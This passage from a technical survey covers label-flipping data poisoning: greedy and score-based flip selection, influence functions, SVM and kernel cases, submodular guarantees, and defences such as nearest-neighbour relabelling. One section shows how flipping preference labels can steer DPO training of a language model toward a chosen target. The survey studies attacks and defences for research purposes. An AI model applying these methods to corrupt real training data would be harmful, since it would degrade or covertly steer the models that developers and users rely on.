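The same 2018 paper proposes a defence that checks each label against the labels of similar examples. Filters that look for unusual inputs had worked well against specially crafted training points, but *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples* found label flips much harder to detect this way, because the inputs are genuine.

For each training point, the defence finds the k nearest other training points and their most common label. If at least a fraction η of those neighbours (from 0.5 to 1) have that label, the point receives it. Otherwise the point keeps its own label. The defender can repeat the procedure until no labels change.

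Paudice's group expected an aggressive attack to flip points far from the decision boundary. This makes sense with the hinge loss, because the training update from each misclassified point opposes the current weights in proportion to the point's distance from the boundary. A distant flip can therefore shift the classifier more than a nearby one. But a distant point usually has neighbours from its own class, and most of them will still have the correct label. If the attacker has flipped 20% of the labels, scattered evenly, and all 11 nearest neighbours of a point truly belong to its class, the chance that six or more of them have flipped labels is about 1.2%. Near the boundary, where the classes mix, the neighbours are a less reliable guide to a point's true label.

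In the experiments with the defence, flipping 20% of the labels left the error about the same as on clean data for BreastCancer and Spambase, and only slightly higher for MNIST. When there was no attack, the defence made the classifier slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to its changing some genuine labels. They argue that these mistakes should affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. That is plausible for their data, where the smaller class always had at least 37% of the examples. If one class is rare, its members will more often have neighbours from the other class, and the defence could change many of their labels.

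The main experiment used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so this threshold is always met and the defence replaces every point's recorded label with its neighbours' vote. Higher thresholds keep more of the original labels. On BreastCancer, they made the defence less effective against the attack but slightly better when there was no attack.

The choice of k involves a similar trade-off. Larger values did better on BreastCancer when many labels were flipped, and smaller ones did slightly better when few or none were. The best value also varies between data sets. *Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (2024), which used a similar method against random flips, selected k = 3 for four data sets, 5 for another and 33 for the last.

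Paudice's group chose k using the 100 validation points, which they assume the attacker cannot alter. This trusted set was as large as the training set in their experiment, although they describe such a set as small, which it might be in a real system. A defender with 100 trusted points could have thrown away the suspect data and trained on those points instead, and they don't compare the defence with this option.

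The defence also needs a distance measure that reflects the true classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tested a similar check on images of dogs and cats, scoring each image by the share of its neighbours with a different label. When the distances came from a network trained on the altered labels, a flipped image scored as more suspicious than an unflipped one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With a network that had never seen the labels, this happened 97% of the time.

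### Attackers who expect the defence

The greedy attack in the 2018 experiments did not account for the relabelling defence. Paudice's group left the study of attackers who try to avoid detection for future work, so their results show only that relabelling stops an attacker who does not expect it.

In principle, an attacker who knows about the defence can plan around it. At η = 0.5, the learner trains on nearest-neighbour predictions, so the attacker's task is closely related to flipping labels against a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* gives an approximation algorithm for that problem. Greedy search can also account for the defence, with no extra training runs, by relabelling the data before training in each trial.

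Muñoz-González and colleagues made a first attempt at less conspicuous flips in 2019. They considered ordinary label flipping "clearly more detectable" than their own attack, so for a fairer comparison they flipped the points closest to the average of the other class. These flips still raised the classifier's error, but by less than the artificial images from their own attack did. However, they tested the flips against a filter for unusual inputs, not against nearest-neighbour relabelling.

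*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* comes closer to a direct test, although the attacker there wanted to plant a backdoor and the defender deleted suspicious images instead of relabelling them. The attacker knew how the neighbour check worked and used only flips that it would rate as fairly ordinary. Deleting the most suspicious images then reduced the backdoor's success only modestly. But limiting the flips in this way had already removed much of the backdoor's strength, because few images resemble examples of another class. The attack kept some of its effect between dogs and cats, which look alike, but almost none between trucks and deer.

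## Ranking labels by a score instead of retraining

Greedy flipping retrains the model many times, which is practical for a linear classifier with 100 training examples, but a single training run on a large neural network can take hours or days. Attacks that build their poison one point at a time are slow even on small networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) timed one that inserts crafted images equal to 3% of the training set. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it took 27 hours against logistic regression, 239 hours against a three-layer network and 2,153 hours (about 90 days) against a small convolutional network.

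Ranking labels by a score avoids most of the retraining. The attacker trains one model on the clean labels, uses it to predict how much damage each flip would do, and flips the labels with the highest predicted damage. How well the attack works depends on how accurate these predictions are.

### Distance from the decision boundary

The simplest scores are geometric. For a linear classifier with weights w, an input x lies at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from the boundary, so we can compute every training point's distance after training the model once.

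A nearest-first attack flips the labels of the points closest to the boundary, on the grounds that these points most determine its exact position and that a wrong label on an ambiguous example is hard to notice. Each flip tends to do little damage, however, because the learner can fit it by moving the boundary only slightly.

A furthest-first attack flips the points that the classifier gets right by the widest margin. With the hinge loss, flipping a point that scores 5 on the correct side raises its loss by 6, compared with 0.2 for a point that scores 0.1, so flipping the distant point has more influence on the boundary. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert used both rules as baselines for their own attack.

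Neither rule uses the validation data. A point may be far from the boundary in a direction that hardly matters for other inputs, and flipping the labels of several distant points may pull the boundary in different directions.

### The 2011 heuristic for support vector machines

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* combines a score with a little retraining. An SVM's boundary depends only on its support vectors, which are the training points on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of it. Removing any other point would not move the boundary.

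Biggio, Nelson and Laskov favour flipping points that are correctly classified and well beyond the margin over points that are already support vectors. Once flipped, such a point is deep on the wrong side, so it is likely to become a support vector that strongly influences the boundary.

The attack also draws a random boundary and favours points that this boundary classifies correctly too, to stop the flips from cancelling out. Flipping these points pushes the trained boundary away from the random one, so the flips' effects add up. The attack repeats this with new random boundaries, trains an SVM on each resulting flip set, and keeps the set that gives the highest error. It therefore needs one training run per random boundary, however many labels there are.

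### A first-order estimate for logistic regression

A better score estimates the change in validation loss directly. Logistic regression is a linear classifier with a smooth loss, which makes the calculation short. With m training examples and labels of +1 and −1, training minimises

$$J(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i)}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Example i contributes −(1/m)σ(−y_i w·x_i)y_i x_i to the gradient of J. After a flip, its contribution is +(1/m)σ(y_i w·x_i)y_i x_i. Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the difference is

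$$\frac1m\,y_i x_i,$$

whatever the weights are. Each flip thus adds a fixed vector to the training gradient.

At the trained weights ŵ, the gradient is zero, so after the flip it equals (1/m)y_i x_i and the weights have to move. A small move Δw changes the gradient by about HΔw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J:

$$H=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \sigma(\hat w\cdot x_j)\,\sigma(-\hat w\cdot x_j)\,x_jx_j^{\top}+\lambda I.$$

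H measures how strongly the training data and the penalty resist a move in each direction. Setting the new gradient to zero gives the estimated move, and multiplying by the gradient g of the validation loss gives the estimated damage:

$$\Delta w\approx-\frac1m H^{-1}y_ix_i,\qquad \text{score}_i=g\cdot\Delta w=-\frac1m\,y_i\,g^{\top}H^{-1}x_i.$$

The attacker solves the linear system Hv = g once, and each label's score is then −(1/m)y_i(v·x_i). Computing each score takes one multiplication per feature, whereas Paudice and colleagues train a classifier for each label they evaluate.

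The formula also shows that furthest-first gives the same ranking as the score when v points directly opposite to ŵ, because the score is then proportional to y_i(ŵ·x_i). But moving the weights in that direction mostly shrinks them. Without a constant term, shrinking all the weights in proportion raises the loss on correctly classified points but changes no prediction. To cause errors, the flips must also turn the boundary, which the random boundaries in the 2011 heuristic are meant to ensure.

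### A worked example

In a small example, the training set has ten points with two features, and λ = 0.1. Six points use only the first feature, with three at (1, 0) labeled +1 and three at (−1, 0) labeled −1. The other four use only the second, with two at (0, 1) labeled +1 and two at (0, −1) labeled −1. The single validation point is at (1, 1) and has true label +1.

Training gives ŵ = (1.293, 1.043) and a validation loss of 0.092. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 0.201 and 0.177, and the validation gradient is (−0.088, −0.088). Flipping a label in the first group adds (0.1, 0) to the training gradient, so the first weight should fall by about 0.1/0.201 = 0.497, and the validation loss should rise by 0.088 × 0.497 = 0.044. Flipping a label in the second group should lower the second weight by 0.1/0.177 = 0.565 and raise the loss by 0.050.

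| Labels flipped | Estimated rise in loss | Rise after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One from the first group | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| One from the second group | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Two from the second group | 0.100 | 0.150 |

The score ranks the groups correctly. A flip in the second group does more damage because fewer other examples constrain that weight. Without H, all ten labels would get the same score.

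But the last row is off by a third, for two reasons. First, the score underestimates the effect of a single flip. Each flip alone raises the loss by 0.061, so two should add 0.122, but their scores sum to 0.100. Second, the flips interact, which accounts for the remaining 0.028. The first flip moves the validation point closer to the boundary, where the loss is steeper, so the second flip raises the loss more than it would alone. A more accurate estimate for single flips would not remove this second error, because adding up scores assumes that the objective is additive.

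### When the first-order estimate is close to zero

Interaction between flips matters most when the attacker wants to raise the general error. The gradient of the average training loss at ŵ, without the penalty, is −λŵ. If the validation data come from the same source and the training set is large, the validation gradient g is also close to −λŵ. With a weak penalty, g is nearly zero because the clean weights nearly minimise the validation loss.

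Most of the damage then comes from the next term in the approximation, ½Δwᵀ H_val Δw, where H_val is the Hessian of the validation loss. This term is quadratic, so doubling Δw quadruples it, and two flips that push the weights in the same direction do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. A ranking of single flips doesn't account for either effect.

An attack on one chosen prediction is less affected by this problem because the gradient at a single point is usually far from zero. Much of the evidence that scores work is about single predictions.

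### Influence functions

The same calculation works for other smooth losses. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics to estimate how a trained model would change if its training data changed. Replacing a training example z with z′ moves the model's parameters θ by approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac1m H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big),$$

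where L is the loss. If z′ is the same input with another label, this is the influence of a flip, and for logistic regression it reduces to the formula above. Koh and Liang point out that the estimate can be used for discrete label changes, because it imagines gradually shifting weight from the old example to the new one.

For large models, the main obstacle is inverting H, which takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid this by computing only products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long as a gradient. An iterative solver then uses these products to find v = H⁻¹g without computing H itself.

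For logistic regression on MNIST, the estimated changes in a test point's loss closely matched the actual changes after retraining for the 500 most influential training points. However, the experiment removed training points instead of flipping their labels. Removing a point changes the training gradient only σ(−y_i ŵ·x_i) times as much as flipping its label does. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, flipping changes the gradient 100 times as much as removal. Close agreement on removals is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate for flips.

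The score for removing a point is larger when the model fits that point badly, but the score for flipping its label doesn't include that factor. An attacker who uses removal scores to choose flips will therefore undervalue confidently classified points.

Distance to the test point is a proxy for influence that takes even less compute, but Koh and Liang found it unreliable. On images of 1s and 7s, some training images with the same label as the test image increased its loss. A score that ignores H would count every image with the same label as helpful, because pixel values are never negative.

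Neural networks violate the assumptions further, because training may stop before reaching a minimum and the loss may have more than one. A common shortcut is to freeze every layer except the last. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* notes that a network with a linear last layer becomes logistic regression when the previous layer's outputs are used as features. The shortcut is exact only if the learner also freezes the earlier layers, because otherwise the flips change the features too.

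It is less clear how much harm well-chosen flips do to a network that trains all its layers. In Lu and colleagues' tests, mislabelling with a 3% budget lowered accuracy on MNIST by 1.52 percentage points for logistic regression, but by only 0.05 for a three-layer network and 0.01 for a convolutional one. Their rule changed label y to 10 − y without selecting harmful examples, so the results are weak evidence of what a good score could achieve.

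### Scoring once or after every flip

One-shot ranking computes all the scores on the clean model and flips the p highest. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used it to look for the fewest label changes that reverse one prediction of a regularised logistic regression. They estimate how much each flip would change the predicted probability, sort the flips, and add up the estimates from the top until the total crosses the decision threshold. (Their printed formula for the weight change lacks the minus sign.)

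The search took between 19 and 300 milliseconds per test point. It returned a flip set for almost every test point on film reviews, hate speech and tweets, for about 77% on essay grading and for 61% on loan records. When Yang and colleagues retrained the model with those flips, the prediction changed in 87% of cases on hate speech but only about half on essays. They claim in their abstract that relabelling under 2% of the training data can "always flip a prediction", but these results don't support that.

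The success rates are a strict test of the score, though, because the search stops as soon as the estimated total crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate makes the attack fail. If the estimates were too high as often as too low, roughly half the attacks would fail even with small errors. An attacker with flips left in the budget could add a few more as a safety margin.

The attacker can instead retrain after each flip and recompute every score. In the worked example, the second flip in the second group has a score of 0.050 on the clean model. Recomputing after the first flip raises it to 0.073, closer to the actual 0.089. The new scores account for earlier flips, but they are still first-order estimates, and the attack still never undoes a flip.

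Choosing 1,500 flips in the ten-class image data takes one training run with one-shot ranking, about 1,500 runs with scores recomputed after every flip, and 665 million with greedy flipping. Recomputing after every 50 flips would take only 30 runs, but each flip would again be chosen without accounting for the others in its batch.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) recomputed the scores after every flip in an attack on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. The attack froze all but the last layer of a pretrained network, so each update took little computation. For more than 99% of the test images, 23 flips or fewer changed the prediction. On 13,007 images of 1s and 7s, the same paper kept the better of two attacks for each test image, one based on influence and the other on distance to the test image. With 500 flips, accuracy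 fell from about 99% to 47%.

The attacker could choose different flips for each test image, so these figures don't measure how far one set of flips would lower overall accuracy. The paper describes the attacks as "quite rudimentary" and predicts that better ones would need fewer flips. It doesn't report results for one-shot ranking, so we can't tell from it how much recomputing helped.

### Flips in preference data

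The fixed gradient shift also appears when language models learn from preference data, where a flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these comparisons without building a separate model of human preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a simplified version in which the probability of an answer is proportional to e^(θ·ψ). Here ψ is a fixed list of the answer's features, and θ holds the trainable parameters.

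In this log-linear model, DPO is a form of logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. If d_i is that difference, o_i is the label (+1 or −1), and β is a constant that scales the scores, a flip adds

$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,d_i$$

to the training gradient, whatever θ is. (The paper adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so there is no factor of 1/m.)

The attacker wants training to end at a chosen target θ†. Let g† be the gradient of the clean training objective at θ†. Each flip shifts this gradient, so after the flips it equals g† plus the sum of the shifts. The objective has a single minimum, so training ends at θ† if the shifts add up to −g†. Unlike the influence estimate, this condition is exact, because the attacker calculates the gradient at θ† instead of extrapolating from the clean model. If the sum differs from −g† by a vector of length r, the trained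 parameters are within r/λ of θ†, where λ is again the strength of the penalty.

### Why sorting fails when the goal is a distance

The attacker now has to choose shifts whose sum comes close to a vector t = −g†. The squared distance for a flip set F is

$$\Big\lVert t-\sum_{i\in F}v_i\Big\rVert^2=\lVert t\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in F}\big(\lVert v_i\rVert^2-2\,t\cdot v_i\big)+2\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in F}}v_i\cdot v_j.$$

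The last sum depends on pairs of flips, so no score for single flips can capture it. Suppose t = (3, 2), the budget is two flips, and the available shifts are two copies of (3, 0) and one of (0, 2). Alone, either copy of (3, 0) leaves a distance of 2, while (0, 2) leaves a distance of 3. Sorting therefore picks both copies of (3, 0), which add up to (6, 0). That is √13 from the target, the same distance as with no flips. Choosing one copy of (3, 0) and (0, 2) reaches the target exactly.

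Greedy matching pursuit finds this pair. It tracks the residual r, the part of the target still missing, and at each step picks the unused shift with the largest |v_i·r|/‖v_i‖, which measures how well the shift lines up with r. It then subtracts that shift from r. After choosing (3, 0), the residual is (0, 2), so the second copy of (3, 0) scores zero. The shifts never change, so the search requires no retraining.

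As printed, the rule uses the absolute value, so it can choose a shift that points away from the residual. Subtracting that shift makes the residual longer. Dropping the absolute value would prevent this.

The guarantee for this method depends on coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two shifts. Suppose some set of K flips reaches the target exactly, and the shifts have lengths between b and B. If

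$$\mu<\frac{b}{(2K-1)B},$$

greedy matching pursuit picks one flip from that set at every step and finds all of it after K steps. A similar condition covers targets that the flips can only reach approximately.

For ten flips with shifts of equal length, this condition requires every pair of shifts to have an absolute cosine below 1/19, or about 0.05. Two comparisons between similar pairs of answers would be enough to violate it. Even 200 random vectors in 200 dimensions had a coherence of 0.197, so the guarantee covered only three flips. In practice, the method recovered most of the correct flips well beyond three, and the share it recovered fell gradually as the number of flips grew.

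The paper also reports a test of the attack on the Stanford Human Preferences data set. With 50 comparisons and seven flips to find, greedy matching pursuit recovered all seven in about 0.0001 seconds. A method that searches for the whole set jointly took 0.69 seconds to find the same seven. The model retrained on the altered data was 0.224 from the clean model and only 0.012 from the target, by a measure of the difference in answer probabilities.

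However, the researchers created each target by choosing a set of flips first, so they knew a small solution existed. A real attacker would start from a desired behaviour, and there might be no combination of flips that produces it. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard in general. For models that aren't log-linear, the shift caused by a flip generally changes during training, so the exact calculation doesn't apply.

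### Removing the comparisons with the largest shifts

A defender can use the fixed shifts too. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose deleting the K comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its shift but doesn't change its length, so the attacker can't alter this ranking. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

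They tested both versions on 160,000 training comparisons, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest shifts, the trained model diverged from a cleanly trained one by 0.155 under standard DPO, 0.064 with the softer version and 0.018 with deletion. This attack is the best case for deletion, because with the correct K it removes every flipped comparison.

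The benefit was much smaller against greedy matching pursuit. With an added penalty that kept the parameters close to their starting values, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. At smaller budgets, losing good data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

The defence bounds how far any K flips can move the trained model, provided that training stays within a limited region. But an attacker who expects deletion can flip K of the remaining comparisons, and those flips make up a larger share of the smaller dataset. If K is 30% of the original data, the share rises from 30% to 43%. The guaranteed limit on the gradient shift from flips therefore improves only if the deleted shifts are, on average, at least 1.43 times as long as the longest remaining one.

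## When greedy selection finds the best set or comes provably close

Greedy flipping and score rankings both choose flips one at a time. If each flip does a fixed amount of damage, whatever else the attacker flips, both methods find the best flip set. If flips interact, but only by reducing each other's damage, greedy flipping still does at least a known fraction of the best set's damage. Both results have short proofs, but showing that an attack on a trained classifier meets their conditions is harder.

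### Why sorting works when the contributions add up

Suppose that flipping label i always adds g_i to the attacker's objective. For a flip set F, the objective is then

$$f(F)=f(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in F}g_i.$$

The best set within a budget of p flips is the p labels with the largest positive contributions, or all those with positive contributions if there are fewer than p.

The proof is an exchange argument, which improves any other set step by step. Removing a flip with a negative contribution raises the objective, and so does adding one with a positive contribution if the budget has room. If the set contains flip i but not a flip j with g_j > g_i, swapping them raises the objective by g_j − g_i. Every step stays within the budget. Apart from ties and flips that contribute zero, the only set that no step can improve is the one with the p largest positive contributions.

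Greedy flipping finds this set because each label's marginal gain is the same in every round, which also means the attacker doesn't need to retrain after each flip. With 100 labels, an attacker could measure every contribution in 101 training runs, one on the clean labels and one with each label flipped, and use the results to choose any number of flips.

### Support vector machines with equal weights

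An SVM without a constant term predicts the sign of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,Q_{ti},$$

where Q_ti is the kernel's measure of similarity between the input t and training example i. Training sets the weights α_i, each between 0 and a constant C. A smaller C means a stronger penalty on large weights in the classifier.

Flips usually interact through the α_i. Flipping one label can change the weights of many examples, and with them the contributions of labels that the attacker left alone. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that this cannot happen if

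$$\max_i\sum_j|Q_{ij}|\le\frac1C.$$

Under this condition every α_i equals C, whatever the labels are. To see why, consider what training minimises:

$$-\sum_i\alpha_i+\frac12\sum_i\sum_j\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_iy_j\,Q_{ij}.$$

The derivative with respect to α_i is Σ_j α_j y_i y_j Q_ij − 1. Since no α_j exceeds C, this is at most C Σ_j|Q_ij| − 1, which the condition keeps at or below zero. Raising any weight never increases the objective, so all the weights end at their upper limit. In a normal SVM, an example's weight stops rising once the classifier gets that example right by the full margin. With C this small, the classifier cannot get any training example right by more than that margin.

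The condition becomes stricter as the training set grows. If each of 50,000 examples has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to every other example, C can be at most about 1/25,000. A small C can lower accuracy on clean data, but Mohgaonkar's group found that accuracy stayed competitive on CIFAR-10. On their MNIST features, the condition allowed values of C on the order of 100, so it barely restricted the choice of C.

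### A five-label example

With equal weights, C no longer affects the sign, and the prediction depends on a sum with one term per label. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, which changes the sum by twice the term's size. For example, if five labels give a sum of 1.5, the prediction is +.

| Label | Recorded class | Similarity to the test input | Contribution | Sum after flipping only this label |
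|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | + | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | + | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | − | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | − | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

To make the sum negative, the flipped contributions must add up to more than 0.75, half the current sum. No single label contributes that much. Labels 1 and 2 together contribute 1.3, and flipping both takes the sum to −1.1, so the smallest number of flips that changes this prediction is two. In general, no set of k labels contributes more than the k labels with the largest contributions, so if flipping those isn't enough, no other k flips are enough.

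For more than two classes, Mohgaonkar's group train one SVM per class and predict the class with the highest score. An attacker who wants a rival class to overtake the predicted one can relabel similar examples of the predicted class as the rival. Each flip closes the gap by twice the example's similarity, since it lowers one score and raises the other. Relabelling a similar example from a third class as the rival closes the gap by its similarity only once. Choosing the flips that close the gap most gives the fewest flips needed for each rival, and the smallest of these numbers is the fewest flips that change the prediction. A third class may overtake both, but that also changes the prediction.

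Forcing one particular class to win is harder, because it has to beat all the others at once. Mohgaonkar's group describes that problem as NP-hard and computes upper and lower bounds on the number of flips instead.

### The link to wide neural networks

The same reasoning applies to some neural networks through the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under this kernel if small changes in the network's parameters affect its outputs for both inputs in similar ways. Formally, the kernel is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters, averaged over the random starting parameters. An infinitely wide network trained with the SVM's loss makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel. If C is small enough, sorting therefore finds the fewest flips that change one of the network's predictions.

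The result is only approximate for a real network. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with high probability. The factor ln w/√w is about 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million. This difference can change the sign of the output for an input near the boundary.

Networks trained with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights don't need a small C. In the infinitely wide limit they match kernel regression, where label i contributes y_i times

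$$\big[(Q_{\text{train}}+\lambda I)^{-1}Q_t\big]_i.$$

Here Q_train holds the similarities between all pairs of training examples, and Q_t holds those between the test input and each training example. This factor does not contain the labels, so the effects of flips on the prediction add up for any penalty strength λ. The disadvantage is that Q_train is large, with 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 examples. When training a single model on all the data, Mohgaonkar's group used kernel regression only for the MNIST images of 1s and 7s.

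### Why many test points break the argument

Sorting finds the best flips for one prediction because a single sum determines it. With many test points there are many sums, and the same flips affect all of them. Suppose a second test input belongs to the − class and is most similar to training points 4 and 5. Flipping their labels could make the classifier misclassify this input, but it would also raise the first input's sum and make that prediction harder to change.

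Counting errors adds a further complication, because an error occurs only when a sum crosses zero. Each flip changes the sum by a fixed amount, but its effect on the error count depends on which labels were flipped before it. If the attacker flips labels 1, 2 and 3 in that order, the first flip takes the first input's sum from 1.5 to 0.1 and causes no error. The second causes one, and the third causes none because the prediction is already wrong.

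### Choosing new flips in every training round

An attacker who can change labels during training can look for the best flips in each round separately. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study a server that trains a model on gradients from many workers. In each round, the server averages the gradients and takes a step in the opposite direction. The attacker knows the current model and controls the labels of a fraction k of the examples in that round, but can change only a fraction b of those.

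The budget therefore limits the number of flips in each round, not the total over training. An attacker who may flip 5% of the labels per round can choose different examples each time, so more than 5% of the examples may be mislabeled over the course of training.

Let g be the honest gradient, which the server would compute from the clean labels, and g̃ the gradient after the flips. A small step of size η changes the clean loss by approximately −η g·g̃. The attacker wants to maximize this change, so it tries to make g·g̃ small or negative.

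The model is softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for several classes, with one list of weights per class. Let g_c be the part of g that belongs to class c. In a round with N examples, relabelling example x from class y to class c adds x/N to the part of the gradient for y and subtracts x/N from the part for c. It therefore changes g·g̃ by (g_y·x − g_c·x)/N. The best replacement label is the class with the largest g_c·x, and the score for the flip is

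$$\Gamma=\max_c\,g_c\cdot x-g_y\cdot x.$$

In each round, the attack flips the labels with the largest positive scores, up to that round's limit. These labels belong to the examples for which a training step on unflipped labels would most raise the correct class's score relative to some other class's.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice makes g·g̃ as small as the round's budget allows. The proof is again the exchange argument, which applies because the server averages the gradients and the model is fixed during the round, so each flip changes the average by a fixed amount.

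### What the theorem leaves out

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's theorem covers only the surrogate objective g·g̃ in one round, although their abstract calls the rule "provably per-epoch optimal for the attacker". The error after training also depends on how long the damage lasts. Suppose each later round of training halves the effect of one flip but reduces the effect of another by only 0.5%. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the first effect remains and 95% of the second. Early in training, the attacker may do better with the second flip even if its score is much lower. Finding the best sequence of flips for the final error remains a combinatorial problem, which El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave for future work.

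Their evidence about accuracy after training comes from experiments. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer neural network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, averaging over six runs. They scaled every image to the same length so that images with large pixel values would not dominate the scores. The chosen flips generally lowered test accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and accuracy dropped measurably even when the attacker changed only a small share of the labels. The random attack chose both the examples and their new labels without using the score, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of picking harmful examples from the benefit of picking harmful labels for them.

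The theorem does not cover the neural network results or the tests with servers that combine gradients in other ways. One server took the median of each coordinate, and another discarded the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. The effects of individual flips do not add up under either rule. The attack still lowered the two-layer network's accuracy, by nearly as much as Little-is-Enough, an attack that sends the server made-up gradients. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that the poisoned gradients are hard to filter out because they come from real inputs with permitted labels. Under ordinary averaging, the attacker's gradients were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than honest ones.

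### Access to more labels or permission to flip more of them

The attacker can change a share kb of all the labels in a round. The same kb can come from controlling many labels and flipping a small share of them, or from controlling few and flipping a large share. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, controlling many labels often did more damage. When the attacker controlled few labels, letting the attacker flip more of them had little effect on accuracy.

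The sorting rule explains this. To flip 5% of all labels, an attacker with access to 10% must flip half of the available ones, while an attacker with access to 50% needs to flip only the top-scoring tenth. If access is random, the chosen flips rank on average around the 75th percentile by score in the first case and the 95th in the second. An attacker with access to only 5% must flip every available label and has no choice of examples, so with two classes the attack is the same as flipping at random.

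Limiting how many labels one account can reach may help defend a labelling system, even if the account can still change just as many.

### When flips overlap

Greedy selection can also do well when flips interact, for example when the objective is submodular. This means that the marginal gain of a flip never rises as the attacker adds other flips. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give the example of the area covered by overlapping discs. A new disc adds only the area that existing discs don't cover, and this area never grows as more discs are placed.

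The standard guarantee for greedy selection requires the objective to be submodular and monotone, where monotone means that an extra flip never lowers it. The budget must also limit the number of flips, counting each one equally. If f(F) is the increase over the clean value from a set of flips F, with f(∅) = 0, greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces the result to work from 1978 and notes that the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

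The proof compares the greedy set F_t after t rounds with a best set O of p flips. Because f is monotone, adding all of O to F_t gives at least f(O). Add the flips in O one at a time. By submodularity, none of them adds more than it would have added directly to F_t, and that is at most the gain from the next greedy choice. There are at most p flips to add, so

$$f(O)-f(F_t)\le p\,\big[f(F_{t+1})-f(F_t)\big].$$

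Each round therefore closes at least a fraction 1/p of the remaining gap. After p rounds the gap is at most (1 − 1/p)^p f(O), which is less than f(O)/e. The guarantee is stronger for small budgets, at 100% of f(O) for one flip, 75% for two and 70% for three.

The percentage applies to the increase in the objective, not to its final value. If the clean error is 2% and the best flips would raise it to 22%, greedy flipping will raise it to at least 14.6%. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) describes this factor as the optimal approximation guarantee, so no other fast method has a better guarantee that holds for all monotone submodular objectives.

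### Greedy selection on a small graph

The number of edges that touch a chosen set of vertices is monotone and submodular, because each edge counts only once. In one example graph, a central vertex is joined to three others, each of which is also joined to its own leaf. The graph has six edges, and the attacker may choose three vertices.

The centre touches three edges, each middle vertex touches two, and each leaf touches one, so greedy selection starts with the centre. After that, no vertex adds more than one edge, so three choices cover five edges. Choosing the three middle vertices covers all six edges. Greedy selection gets 83% of the optimum, more than the guaranteed 70%, but it can't undo the first choice because it never removes a vertex.

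In the 3-nearest-neighbour construction, greedy flipping would therefore cause five errors on this graph when six are possible. The guarantee applies to this construction if the attacker never flips the − labels. Flipping them never helps the attacker, and allowing it breaks monotonicity because it can correct errors.

### Guarantees between the two cases

Curvature measures how far a monotone submodular objective is from being additive. Each flip has a ratio, which is its marginal gain when the attacker makes it last divided by its gain when the attacker makes it first. The curvature κ is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. Greedy selection achieves at least (1 − e^(−κ))/κ of the optimum. This guarantee rises to 100% as κ approaches 0, matching the additive case. If every flip keeps at least half of its original gain, the guarantee is 79%. In the small graph, a middle vertex adds two edges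 if chosen first and none if chosen last, so κ is 1 and the guarantee is the usual 63%.

Another measure, the submodularity ratio γ, covers monotone objectives that aren't submodular. Dutta and colleagues define it as the lowest value, over all possible cases, of the sum of the gains from adding several elements separately divided by the gain from adding them together. The objective is submodular when γ is 1. For lower values, the guarantee falls to 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39% when γ is 0.5.

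In the five-label example, γ = 0 for the error on the test input, because flipping label 1 or label 2 alone causes no error but flipping both does. The guarantee is therefore useless if the attacker scores flips by the errors they cause. Greedy selection finds the exact solution to the same problem if it scores flips by their effect on the sum.

### The attacks in the Wisconsin report

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, a technical report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, apply submodular guarantees to two attacks, one of which flips labels. The attacker chooses a target model h* and wants the altered labels to fit it well. If φ is the training loss, the gain from flipping label i is

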